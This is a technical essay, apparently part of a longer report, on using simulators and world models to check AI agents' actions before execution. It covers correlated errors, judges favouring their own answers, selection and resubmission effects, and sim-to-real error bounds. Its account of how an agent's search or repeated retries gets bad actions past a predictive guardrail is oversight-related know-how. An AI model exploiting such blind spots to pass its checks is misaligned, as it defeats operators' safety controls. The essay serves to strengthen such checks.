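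Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models that work with images and text an exact copy of the environment in which to try actions before taking them, so the predictions contained no errors. The tasks included box-pushing puzzles and moving objects with a simulated robot arm. Six of the nine models had a lower average success rate with the copy than without it. GPT-5 used the copy in 21% of tasks, and its success rate barely changed, from 47% to 48%. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly every task and fell from 35% to 27%. Requiring the models to simulate before acting made the average drop in success rate larger.

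The models often kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Part of the loss may come from the test's design, because each simulated action used up one of a limited number of turns. The tests also measured task success, not safety. Qian and colleagues suggest that an agent should simulate several options and compare them, instead of using the simulator to confirm its first idea.

### When text predictions are accurate

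In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models correctly predict the next state in five text environments. They compared models given three examples in the prompt with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained on at least 40,000 recordings from each environment. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real text exactly, so even harmless rewording counted as wrong.

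| Environment | Best prompted model | Trained 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| Responses from software tools (StableToolBench) | 0% | 48.9% |

Predictions were most accurate where fixed rules determine the outcome. A shop's search results or an unfamiliar tool's output depend on facts the model may never have seen. Computer-using agents do much of their work in settings like these, and guardrails like SafePred usually rely on prompted models.

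Li and colleagues also let agents complete whole tasks in their trained simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. In the text adventures, GPT-4o-mini won every game in the simulator but only 69% of those games when replayed, a false clearance risk of 31%. GPT-5 also won in the real environment every game it had won in the simulator. Both agents used the same simulator, trained on recordings of GPT-4o, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker agents taking actions unlike those in the recordings.

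In the shopping tasks, errors in the simulated search results disrupted later steps. A GPT-4o agent's replayed purchases succeeded 56% as often as its direct purchases in the real environment. This relative success rate rose to nearly 100% when each simulation started from real search results. A guardrail can also start from real data by taking a fresh copy of the screen before each check.

The same paper has some of the best evidence in favour of predictive checks. In WebShop, checking out ends the task, so the agent cannot correct a wrong purchase. Li and colleagues let agents simulate the checkout first and buy only if the model predicted success. With at most two checks per task, all seven agents succeeded more often. GPT-5's success rate rose from 51.0% to 53.3% and GPT-4-turbo's from 17.7% to 33.3%. When up to 50 checks were allowed, GPT-4-turbo's rate fell to 25.6%, perhaps because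 the repeated predictions changed how the agent behaved. Li and colleagues do not report how many of the approved purchases were wrong, so the false clearance risk is unknown. But checking only the step that can't be undone should require far fewer predictions than checking every click.

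## Can the agent and the simulator share the same errors?

When a language model checks its own proposals, the error that led it to propose a bad action may also lead it to predict a good outcome, so the agent and the simulator share that error. A bad action can also pass the check when their errors are unrelated. An agent that tries many proposals, or picks the one with the best prediction, tends to end up with one that the simulator gets wrong. A more independent simulator reduces shared errors, but because of this selection effect, an agent that is allowed to keep trying can eventually get a bad action past it too.

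Suppose an agent's proposals are wrong in 5% of cases. If the simulator misses 10% of these errors, it approves wrong proposals in 0.5% of all cases. If it misses 60% because it relies on the same assumptions as the agent, it approves them in 3%. Testing the simulator on its own would not reveal the difference, because its overall error rate could be 10% in both scenarios. In the first, its errors are spread evenly across all cases, while in the second, 30% of them fall in the 5% of cases where the agent is also wrong.

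The agent and the simulator can share errors because they were trained on the same data. Wang and colleagues warn that using a single model both to predict the future and to choose or score actions risks common-mode failure, in which one fault defeats several components at once. The agent and the simulator can also share an error without sharing a model. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (Ko and Lin, 2026) describes a system for four virtual production lines that sort surgical instruments. An LLM turns an operator's request into candidate strategies, and a digital twin runs each one. In one test, the LLM mistranslated a priority rule, and the wrong rule reached the simulation. After such an error, a plan can pass the simulation without doing what the operator asked, however accurately the twin models the robots.

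### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers have long tried to make systems more reliable by using independently written programs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without contact, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same run about three times in a million.

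Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random cases. Of the 27, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent.

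Some pairs of programs would have been poor checks on each other. One Virginia version failed on 323 of the million cases, and an Irvine version that was right on 99.9% of the million failed on all 323 of them. In those cases, comparing the two outputs would have revealed an error only if the programs gave different wrong answers.

The shared faults came from gaps in the students' knowledge. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student computed the angle at one of the points and checked for 0 degrees but forgot 180. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when the arithmetic has limited precision. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in versions from both universities, so separating the teams had not prevented shared faults. Knight and Leveson did not attribute these faults to the specification,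 which had already been debugged with the help of an earlier experiment.

Knight and Leveson studied one small application and concluded only that N-version programming may still help, but less than the theory predicts. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements.

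*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Its 69 configurations drew on five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of them produced a program that passed the 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, whereas 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the joint failures involved hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

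Correlated errors reduce the value of a second opinion but don't necessarily eliminate it. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases, and 68% of the 17,296 possible trios never failed.

The remaining value depends on where the versions come from. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30%. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the prompt. Using the agent's own model with a new prompt as the simulator would therefore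 probably provide little independence.

### Similar mistakes in different language models

Running the agent and the simulator on different companies' models reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On another with 349 models and more options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

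These rates affect a check through a simple product:

Share of the agent's errors missed = Pr[simulator wrong | agent wrong] × Pr[same mistake | both wrong]

Suppose the simulator is wrong in 30% of the cases that the agent gets wrong. If the two make the same mistake in a third of the cases where both are wrong, the check misses 10% of the agent's errors. If they do so in 60% of those cases, it misses 18%. For the check to miss 60% of the agent's errors, as in the opening example, the simulator would also have to be wrong far more often in the cases that the agent gets wrong.

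Kim and colleagues also examined what makes two models share errors. On the smaller leaderboard, coming from the same company added 2 percentage points to the models' agreement on wrong answers, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than 5. On the larger leaderboard, company and architecture mattered more than accuracy. In both datasets, more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when their makers and designs differed. Some of this may come from faulty answer keys, since two good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong.

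Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models. Their similarity measure subtracts the agreement that two models would reach by chance given their accuracies, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions. When they compared each model only with models from other developers, mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose. Harder questions explained little of the effect.

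Goel and colleagues also tested how similarity affects a judge, here a model that marks free-text answers as right or wrong from its own knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, even after controlling for accuracy. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also links dependence between models to judges that approve too many answers, and finds that such dependence extends beyond shared architecture.

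Models are even worse at judging their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, including their own. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than the other models', with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A model that accepts 20% of the others' errors would therefore accept between 37% and 68% of its own. The judges didn't know which model had written each answer, so favouritism towards a known author cannot explain the difference. They probably found their own answers convincing for the same reasons that had led them to write them.

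Simulators predict outcomes, so forecasting errors are a closer comparison than errors on exam questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. If three forecasts have errors of equal size with that correlation, averaging them reduces the typical error by only 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. Part of the correlation arises because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. But the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, so such events probably don't explain all of it.

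An operator can try to measure which models differ in a useful way. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file compressor. Two models' texts compress better together if they follow similar patterns. The researchers removed the part of this effect due only to how often each character occurred, then checked how often each pair of models made the same mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks.

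On a scale where 0 means no more shared failure than chance, the pairs most similar on the compression measure scored 0.167. The most different pairs scored 0.086, so even they failed together more often than chance. When the pairs were sorted by differences in the meaning of their answers, the scores at the two ends were nearly the same, at 0.141 and 0.139. With meaning and accuracy held fixed, larger compression differences went with fewer shared failures on all ten benchmarks, but the relationship was modest (a rank correlation of −0.22) and statistically clear on only four.

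A simulator model that differs from the agent's can still miss more of the agent's errors than a similar one if it is weaker. Qwen3.5-27B became safer with predictions from its own model than with those from two other models, perhaps because its own model predicted better or gave feedback the agent could use more easily.

The check can also miss a larger share of errors even when the agent's and simulator's errors are uncorrelated. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), a fixed verifier missed a larger share of errors as the checked model improved, because a stronger model's errors are subtler. If a better agent is wrong in 2.5% of cases instead of 5%, but the check misses 20% of its errors instead of 10%, bad proposals still get through in 0.5% of cases. An operator who upgrades the agent therefore has to measure again what share of errors the check misses.

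### Two simulators that never disagreed

Zhan and colleagues also tested whether a second public simulator, S5-HES, would catch the lamp failures that SimuHome had missed. They compared both simulators' predictions with the recorded outcomes of 160 light trials. S5-HES advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it abstained on questions about what the light or the software would show after 0.05 seconds, which arose in 40 trials. The two simulators agreed on every case that both could judge.

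| | SimuHome alone | Both simulators must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with a verdict on these two properties | 160 (100%) | 120 (75%) |
| Observable effect: passes that failed in the real home | 30 (18.75%) | 21 (17.5%) |
| Reported state: passes that failed in the real home | 20 (12.5%) | 0 (0%) |

For the observable effect, which the camera measured, requiring both passes lowered the false clearance risk by 1.25 percentage points and coverage by 25 percentage points. The whole reduction in risk came from S5-HES abstaining on the 40 trials it could not judge. Those trials included 9 failures, a slightly higher rate than among the rest. S5-HES detected none of the other 21 failures.

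S5-HES also did not detect the 20 failures in the reported state, although its result there looks much better. All 20 occurred at the 0.05-second delay, where it gave no verdict on any trial. An operator could have got the same result from SimuHome alone, with a rule against reading the state in the first tenth of a second. Abstaining was still right for a simulator with such a coarse clock, and it would have kept an agent from acting on those passes.

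A second simulator can help only if it sometimes blocks actions that the first one passes but that actually fail. S5-HES, like SimuHome, passed every case it checked.

### How selection finds a simulator's errors

Now suppose the simulator's errors are random and independent of the agent. In the two-link example, an agent drafts ten repair plans, each of which would actually push the remaining link to 97% of its capacity, over the 95% limit. The simulator's predictions are right on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the agent submits the plan with the lowest predicted load, it submits the one whose load the simulator underestimates most.

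If errors are normally distributed, the best-looking of ten equally good candidates looks about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is, and the best-looking of 100 looks about 2.5 standard deviations better.

| Plans drafted | Real peak of every plan | Average prediction for the best-looking plan | Chance that it passes the 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97.0% | 16% |
| 10 | 97% | 93.9% | 82% |
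| 100 | 97% | 92.0% | Almost 100% |

The simulator is equally accurate in every row, but the rows differ in how many of its errors the agent can choose from. This calculation assumes a separate error for each plan. If one wrong parameter made the simulator score every plan 2 points too low, choosing among the plans would not add to that error.

When plans differ in quality, the one with the lowest predicted peak tends to be a better plan as well as one whose peak the simulator underestimates. If the real peaks also vary around 97% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the plan chosen this way from ten has an average predicted peak of 92.6% and an average real peak of 94.8%. Choosing by simulation is therefore useful, since it lowers the real peak by about 2 points on average. But the prediction for the chosen plan is still about 2 points too low on average, and the plan would exceed the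 limit nearly half the time.

In Ko and Lin's system, a digital twin simulates a small batch of strategies, software removes those that break a mandatory constraint, and the operator sees the one that comes closest to the throughput target. Because the system chooses by simulated result, the number shown for that strategy will tend to be too optimistic, even if the twin's errors average out over the batch. Ko and Lin have not yet compared the twin with physical equipment, so the size of its errors is unknown.

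Resubmitting until a plan passes has a similar effect. If each bad candidate has an independent 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 passes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. Real attempts are rarely independent. Rewording the same plan doesn't change the verdict of a deterministic network simulator. But feedback can make later attempts more likely to pass than the first, as when an agent's second proposal to pour water beside a live power strip scored below the gate's risk limit.

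Retrying is most dangerous when the task has no safe solution. On a quiet night most repair plans are sound, so the agent soon submits one that passes and stops. On a night with a large data transfer, every plan that takes a link out of service is bad. The simulator may reject many of these plans, but if the agent is allowed to keep trying until one passes, that pass must be a false clearance. A long run of rejections is therefore a reason to distrust the next pass.

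### Model exploitation and pessimistic penalties

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, call the selection effect model exploitation. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent practises in a learned world model, and training favours whatever earns the most reward there. Wang and colleagues explain that this can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. For instance, a world model trained on careful robot arm movements might wrongly predict that a cup stays upright when the arm swings at full speed. Fast swings save time, so training would steer the agent towards them even though the model's prediction is wrong.

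A world model can be accurate on its test data and still be a poor guide for planning, because the planner's search determines which predictions matter. An agent can also keep what it learned from a model's mistakes after it stops using the model. If developers train an agent in a world model and then use the same model to check its proposals, training has already selected for behaviour that the check will pass. People can also deliberately cause errors in a learned simulator by manipulating the data or observations it depends on.

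Two methods published in 2020, MOPO and MOReL, made training pessimistic about uncertain predictions. Both train an agent from recorded data alone, so it cannot find out by trying that a prediction was wrong. MOPO reduces the predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here r̂(s, a) is the predicted reward for action a in state s, u(s, a) estimates the model's uncertainty about that step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 2, an unusual action with a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 3 scores 4, while a familiar one with a predicted reward of 7 and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 6. The agent learns to prefer the familiar action.

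MOReL trains several models and ends the simulated run with a large penalty when their predictions differ by more than a threshold. A check before execution could follow MOPO by setting a stricter limit for uncertain predictions, or follow MOReL by abstaining when the disagreement exceeds the threshold.

These penalties depend on the uncertainty estimate. MOPO's theoretical guarantee requires u to be at least as large as the model's real error, but its implementation uses the learned models' own uncertainty estimates, which can be too small. Later work tried to reduce this dependence. COMBO (2021) uses no uncertainty estimate and instead lowers the estimated value of simulated situations far from the recorded data. CAP (2022) adds the penalty to the predicted safety cost and adjusts the penalty's strength according to the safety costs the agent incurs in the real environment. This is useful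 for a safety check because real outcomes can reveal a penalty that is too small, but the agent has to incur some real safety costs first.

### Why agreement in an ensemble is weak evidence

MOPO and MOReL both use an ensemble, a set of models that developers train for the same task from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. The error of each member can be split into two parts:

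Error of member i = c + dᵢ

All members share the part c, while dᵢ belongs to member i alone. The spread of the predictions shows how large the individual parts are, and averaging the predictions reduces those parts, but neither reveals anything about c.

Suppose an operator trains five world models on the records of the 50 repair nights, none of which had a large data transfer. On a night with a large transfer, all five models predict a peak within 2 points of 82%, but the real peak is 97%. The models agree only because they learned from the same nights, so the small spread between their predictions understates their error.

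An ensemble does better when its inputs show that the new situation is unusual. If the models receive the planned transfer as an input and it is far larger than any in training, their predictions may diverge, which serves as a warning. If the record doesn't include planned transfers, the inputs for the busy night look like those for any other night. Even with the right inputs, the members may not disagree, because models of the same design may extrapolate in the same way. Operators can test for this by checking whether the members disagreed in past cases where the ensemble was badly wrong.

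Disagreement is stronger evidence than agreement, because when two predictions conflict, at least one must be wrong. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that use this fact. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much for too long. The Swedish railways also ran two programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the results differed. Both designs need a safe state to fall back on. An operator checking an agent's proposal can usually provide one easily by leaving the system as it is and asking a person.

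### Remedies for shared errors and for selection

Training the simulator on different data helps if that data includes cases missing from the agent's data. Recordings of failed grasps filled such a gap for robot world models that had learned mainly from successful grasps. A second network operator's records might not add the missing cases, because that operator probably also avoids repairs on busy nights.

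A different kind of simulator may help more, as an engineered one could on the busy night that all five learned models got wrong. But the second simulator needs to include the process that the first leaves out. SimuHome and S5-HES were also separate programs, and both still missed the fading lamps. Knight and Leveson made a similar recommendation for software, noting that hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make components fail differently.

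Full independence is even harder to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently when the software must almost never fail. Engineers would need billions of test runs to show that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs, and with that many they could measure the pair's reliability directly instead of assuming independence.

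To guard against the effect of selection, an operator can choose the plan with one simulator and predict its outcome with another. In the first ten-plan example, the simulator used to choose the plan predicts 93.9% for it. A second simulator with independent errors of the same size would predict 97% on average and pass the plan only 16% of the time. This protection is weaker if the agent can resubmit until a plan passes both simulators. A bad plan passes both about 2.5% of the time, so after 50 independent attempts there is a 72% chance that at least one has passed.

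A limit on resubmission addresses this directly. If each bad candidate has a 2% chance of passing, an operator who wants to keep the total chance below 5% can allow only two attempts. Allowing 50 would require a check that passes no more than about 0.1% of bad candidates. The limit has to apply to the task, since an agent could otherwise reset the count by renaming its plan. Plans that the agent tries privately in the same simulator have to count too. The drawback is that the agent will sometimes run out of attempts just before it finds a sound plan. Extra attempts don't always help, though. GPT-4-turbo's shopping succeeded less often with up to 50 simulated checkouts than with two, and the extra chances for a bad candidate to pass may be part of the reason.

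Measurements from the live system can reveal both problems, because real outcomes don't depend on the assumptions built into the agent and the simulator. But the measurements have to cover the actions that the agent selects. In the first ten-plan example, an operator who measured ten random plans would find that the simulator was right on average, while measuring only the chosen plans would show real peaks about 3 points above the predictions.

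## Can a measured simulator error be turned into a safety margin?

An operator who knows the largest error a simulator can make can add it to the predicted value and check whether the sum is within the limit. In the two-link example, the predicted peak is 82% and the limit is 95%. With a simulation gap of 10 points, the real peak is at most 92%, which is within the limit. With a gap of 15 points, the real peak could be anywhere from 67% to 97%, so the link may or may not overload, and the check has to abstain.

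| Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Prediction plus gap is within the limit | Pass |
| Prediction minus gap is over the limit | Fail |
| Anything else | Abstain |

The hard part is finding a gap that holds for the action the agent proposes, and for as many steps as the action takes.

### A robot with too little margin

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, applied this arithmetic to a four-legged robot. After a command to walk at a certain speed, the robot must not overshoot that speed by more than a set amount in the first half second, and it must stay close to it for the next second. The margin is the smallest distance from breaking either rule, and it is negative if the robot breaks one. Over a range of commanded speeds, the researchers looked for the smallest average margin in simulation and the largest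 average difference between simulated and real margins. At every speed, on average:

Real margin ≥ smallest simulated margin − largest difference

In the laboratory, this gave 0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091, so Akella and colleagues expected the robot to fail. But its smallest real margin could have been as high as 0.119 given the same numbers, which justifies only an abstention. The robot did fail, with a margin of −0.045 at its highest forward speed, probably because its battery voltage had dropped and the motors had lost power. A check that relied on the simulated margin of 0.014 alone would have produced a false clearance.

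The gap also depended on where the robot walked. It was smallest in the laboratory and rose to 0.127 on an outdoor ramp of about 4 degrees, where the robot slipped or toppled. So a gap measured on the laboratory floor is not valid on the ramp.

The researchers used Bayesian optimisation to keep the number of hardware runs low. This method fits a curve to the differences measured so far, then tests the speed at which the difference could be largest. Its guarantee depends on the engineers supplying a limit on how sharply the difference can change with speed. If the robot stumbled only at one speed, the search could miss it.

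### How small errors add up over many steps

Some properties are events with no margin to measure, such as whether a robot drops a cup within the next 100 steps. For these, the error to bound is in the simulator's probabilities. The total variation between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose the simulator gives a 0.1% chance of a drop at the next step and the true chance is 0.2%. If the only difference between the two distributions is that the simulator assigns this extra 0.1% to safe outcomes, the total variation is 0.001.

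Suppose the total variation between simulated and real outcomes is at most d at every step, whatever state the system is in. Imagine a simulated run and a real run side by side, starting from the same state, with chance arranged so that they have the same outcome as often as possible. Mathematicians call this a coupling. It leads to a bound in four steps:

1. A coupling can make the two runs agree on the first step with probability at least 1 − d.
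2. As long as they have agreed so far, they are in the same state, so they agree on the next step with probability at least 1 − d.
3. After H steps, the runs are still identical with probability at least (1 − d)ᴴ.
4. Identical runs either both fail or both succeed, so the two failure probabilities can differ only because of runs that have separated.

Therefore:

|Pr[real failure] − Pr[simulated failure]| ≤ 1 − (1 − d)ᴴ ≤ Hd

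Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a more general version in which the two systems need only be in matching states, not identical ones. Matching states look the same in every respect the property refers to and, except with a small probability, lead to matching states again. The bound covers any property over a fixed number of steps, such as reaching the shelf within 50 steps without touching the table.

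Here is the bound for d = 0.001 and a simulated failure rate of 0.1%:

| Steps | Largest possible difference | Highest possible real failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 63.3% |

If a simulator is wrong on one step in a thousand, the operator can certify only that the real failure rate over 100 steps is at most about 9.6%. Making the agent safer in simulation hardly lowers this bound, which is still 9.5% when the simulated failure rate is zero. To certify a real failure rate below 1%, the operator would have to reduce the simulator's per-step error, d, to about 0.00009, or one step in 11,000.

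The bound is exact in the worst case, where the simulator's error at each step consists entirely of missed failures and no failure can be undone. It is loose if the errors concern harmless details, such as whether a dropped sponge lands on its left or right side. It is also loose if large errors occur only in states that the system rarely visits, because d must be at least as large as the error in the worst state. Errors in opposite directions may also cancel, which the bound does not account for.

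Total variation also works badly when small prediction errors don't matter. If the simulator predicts that a gripper will always stop at 40.0 centimetres and the real one always stops at 40.1, the two distributions have no outcome in common. Then d is 1 and the bound is useless, even if a millimetre makes no difference to the task. An engineer can treat nearby positions as matching, but has to show that they stay matched in later steps. Bian and Abate find that a simpler definition of approximate matching used by other researchers is too weak to give a useful bound.

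Because d covers every state and action, the bound holds even for a plan that an agent picked from thousands because it had the best prediction. A simulator's average error doesn't give this guarantee. But few operators could establish d by experiment, because a difference of one in a thousand shows up only about once in a thousand trials, and d has to hold for every state and action. The bound also requires both runs to start from the same state, so it doesn't apply if the simulator's copy of the network is outdated.

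### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning researchers use a related result, the simulation lemma, which bounds the error in a policy's total expected reward instead of its failure probability. Kearns and Singh introduced it in work on how agents should explore unfamiliar environments. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the original bound can be much too large and derives the best possible one.

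Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for every step without an accident, and the task has a 1% chance of ending after each step. The expected number of safe steps is then at most 100. In the usual notation, this 1% chance corresponds to a discount factor γ of 0.99. If the simulator has the rewards right and its transition probabilities are wrong by at most d in total variation, the two limits on the error are:

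Original: γd / (1 − γ)²

Tight: 1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − d))

| d | Original limit | Tight limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 steps | 9.0 steps |
| 0.01 | 99 steps | 49.7 steps |
| 0.05 | 495 steps | 83.2 steps |

The bottom value in the original column is impossible, since the agent can't lose 495 safe steps out of 100. The original derivation adds a new error at every step, even after the simulated and real runs have separated. Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking how much the two distributions still overlap, which is the same idea as following the coupled runs until they separate. For small errors, the two limits are nearly equal.

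An example with two environments proves that the limit can't be improved. In one, the agent stays in a rewarding state forever. In the other, it has a probability d at each step of falling into a state with no reward and no way out.

The lemma also implies that if an agent picks the policy that is best in the simulator, its real expected reward falls short of the best achievable one by at most twice the limit. With d = 0.001, that is about 18 safe steps out of 100. The limit is doubled because the simulator's estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the one the agent picks.

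### Estimating a gap from random trials

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measure the gap as a distance, so that a millimetre counts as a millimetre. They tested small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech that researchers can use remotely, and a four-legged robot. Their simulator treats both as a unicycle, which has only a position and a heading and moves exactly at the commanded speed and turning rate. The method has five steps:

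1. Send the robot to a random position and record its state.
2. Apply a random command to the robot and to the simulator for one simulator step, which is 0.033 seconds for the wheeled robots and 0.1 seconds for the four-legged one.
3. Measure the distance between the real and predicted states, repeat this N times, and keep the largest distance as the gap.
4. Widen the simulator by adding a random disturbance of up to that size at every step.
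5. Run the controller in many random scenarios in the widened simulator, and accept it only if it performs safely there.

The third step comes with a probability and a confidence, which are easy to confuse. Take the distance that 5% of all possible trials exceed. The largest of N measured distances is smaller than this only if all N trials fall in the other 95%, which has a probability of 0.95ᴺ. For N = 59, that is 4.8%. After 59 trials, the engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the largest distance they saw covers at least 95% of further trials. In general, the confidence that the gap covers a share 1 − ε of trials is:

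1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

| Share of trials the gap should cover | Paired trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.5% | 598 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

These numbers are the same for a toy car and a walking robot, and the engineers don't need to know how the errors are distributed. But every trial has to be an independent draw from the same distribution.

For the wheeled robots, Akella and colleagues calculated the gap from 600 trials, enough for it to cover 99.5% of trials. They then checked it against all 2,400 trials they had collected, and it covered at least that share. For the four-legged robot, they used 100 trials, enough to cover 97%.

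The fifth step uses the same formula. The researchers ran each controller in 300 random scenarios in the widened simulator and recorded the worst safety score. With 95% confidence, at least 99% of scenarios score no worse than that. A typical scenario for a wheeled robot had ten fixed obstacles, three moving robots and three possible goals.

The accepted controllers then ran on the real robots without further tuning. The wheeled robots succeeded in all 40 tests and the four-legged robot in all 10. These results are encouraging, but by the same formula, they support with 95% confidence only a success rate of at least 93% for the wheeled robots and at least 74% for the four-legged robot in such scenarios.

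### What a sampled gap leaves uncovered

The measured gap covers one step, while the robots had up to 200 steps to reach their goals. If each step has an independent 0.5% chance of exceeding the gap, only 37% of 200-step runs stay within it throughout. Keeping 95% of runs within the gap would require covering 99.975% of single steps, which takes about 12,000 trials. The controllers may still succeed when a step exceeds the gap, as they did on the hardware, but the guarantee doesn't account for that success.

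Treating a whole run as one trial avoids this problem. In the two-link example, an operator could compare the highest simulated and real loads over each two-hour repair. If the real peak exceeded the simulated peak by at most 10 points across 59 repairs, the operator could be 95% confident that no more than 5% of similar repairs would exceed the prediction by more than 10 points. For a robot, however, each trial then requires a full run on the hardware, which is the kind of testing the method was meant to reduce.

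The researchers widened the simulator by drawing each disturbance at random, so disturbances at different steps tend to cancel. Suppose a robot can drift by up to 1 millimetre per step. Random drifts along one axis typically add up to about 6 millimetres after 100 steps, but a sloping floor that pushes the robot 1 millimetre in the same direction at every step moves it 100 millimetres. The widened simulator allows the 100-millimetre drift, but 300 random runs would almost certainly not produce it. A worst-case check, which assumes that every disturbance pushes in the most harmful direction, would catch it but would also reject more controllers that are sound.

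The most serious limitation for an AI agent is that its proposals aren't random draws. A gap that covers 95% of trials may be far too small for the other 5%, and an agent that searches for plans with good predictions can end up proposing mostly plans from that 5%. The gap also doesn't cover actions that the trials never included. The two-link example has 50 recorded repair nights, nearly the 59 trials that the formula requires, but a gap measured on them doesn't apply to a busy night.

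Searching for the largest gap, as in the walking-speed tests, offers some protection against this kind of selection, but it replaces an assumption about how the trials were drawn with one about how smoothly the error varies.

### A gap that depends on the situation

A single gap for the whole system can also be larger than necessary. Suppose the simulator underestimates the peak by at most 4 points on quiet nights but by up to 15 on busy ones. An operator who adds 15 points to every prediction can't approve a quiet-night repair with a predicted peak of 82%. With a 4-point gap for quiet nights, the highest possible peak is 86% and the repair passes.

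Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, propose a gap that varies with the state x and the command u. They compare simple equations of motion with a detailed simulator whose outcomes vary by chance. The gap function γ must satisfy:

|average outcome in the detailed simulator − outcome of the equations| ≤ γ(x, u)

The method compares two simulators, so it doesn't yet measure the gap between a simulator and a live system. The researchers assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality, and they leave measurements on real robots to future work.

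To find γ, they choose test states so close together that every possible state lies near one of them. From each test state, they run the detailed simulator 1,000 times with each available command and average the results. They then fit the lowest function of a chosen form, such as a polynomial, that lies above all the measured differences. They add one allowance for the error in the averages and another for states between the test states.

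The first allowance assumes a limit on how much outcomes vary by chance, and the second assumes a limit on how fast outcomes change from one state to the next. The researchers estimate both limits from data. If a robot's wheel catches on a crack between two test states, neither the measurements nor the estimate of the second limit will reflect it.

Their main experiment used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in the Gazebo simulator. A controller based on their earlier method, which ignored chance, hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point. The controller based on the new gap function had no collisions in 1,000 runs. Collecting the data took about 8.7 hours. In a second experiment, the new method kept a simulated pendulum within its safe range on average, which the earlier method had failed to do.

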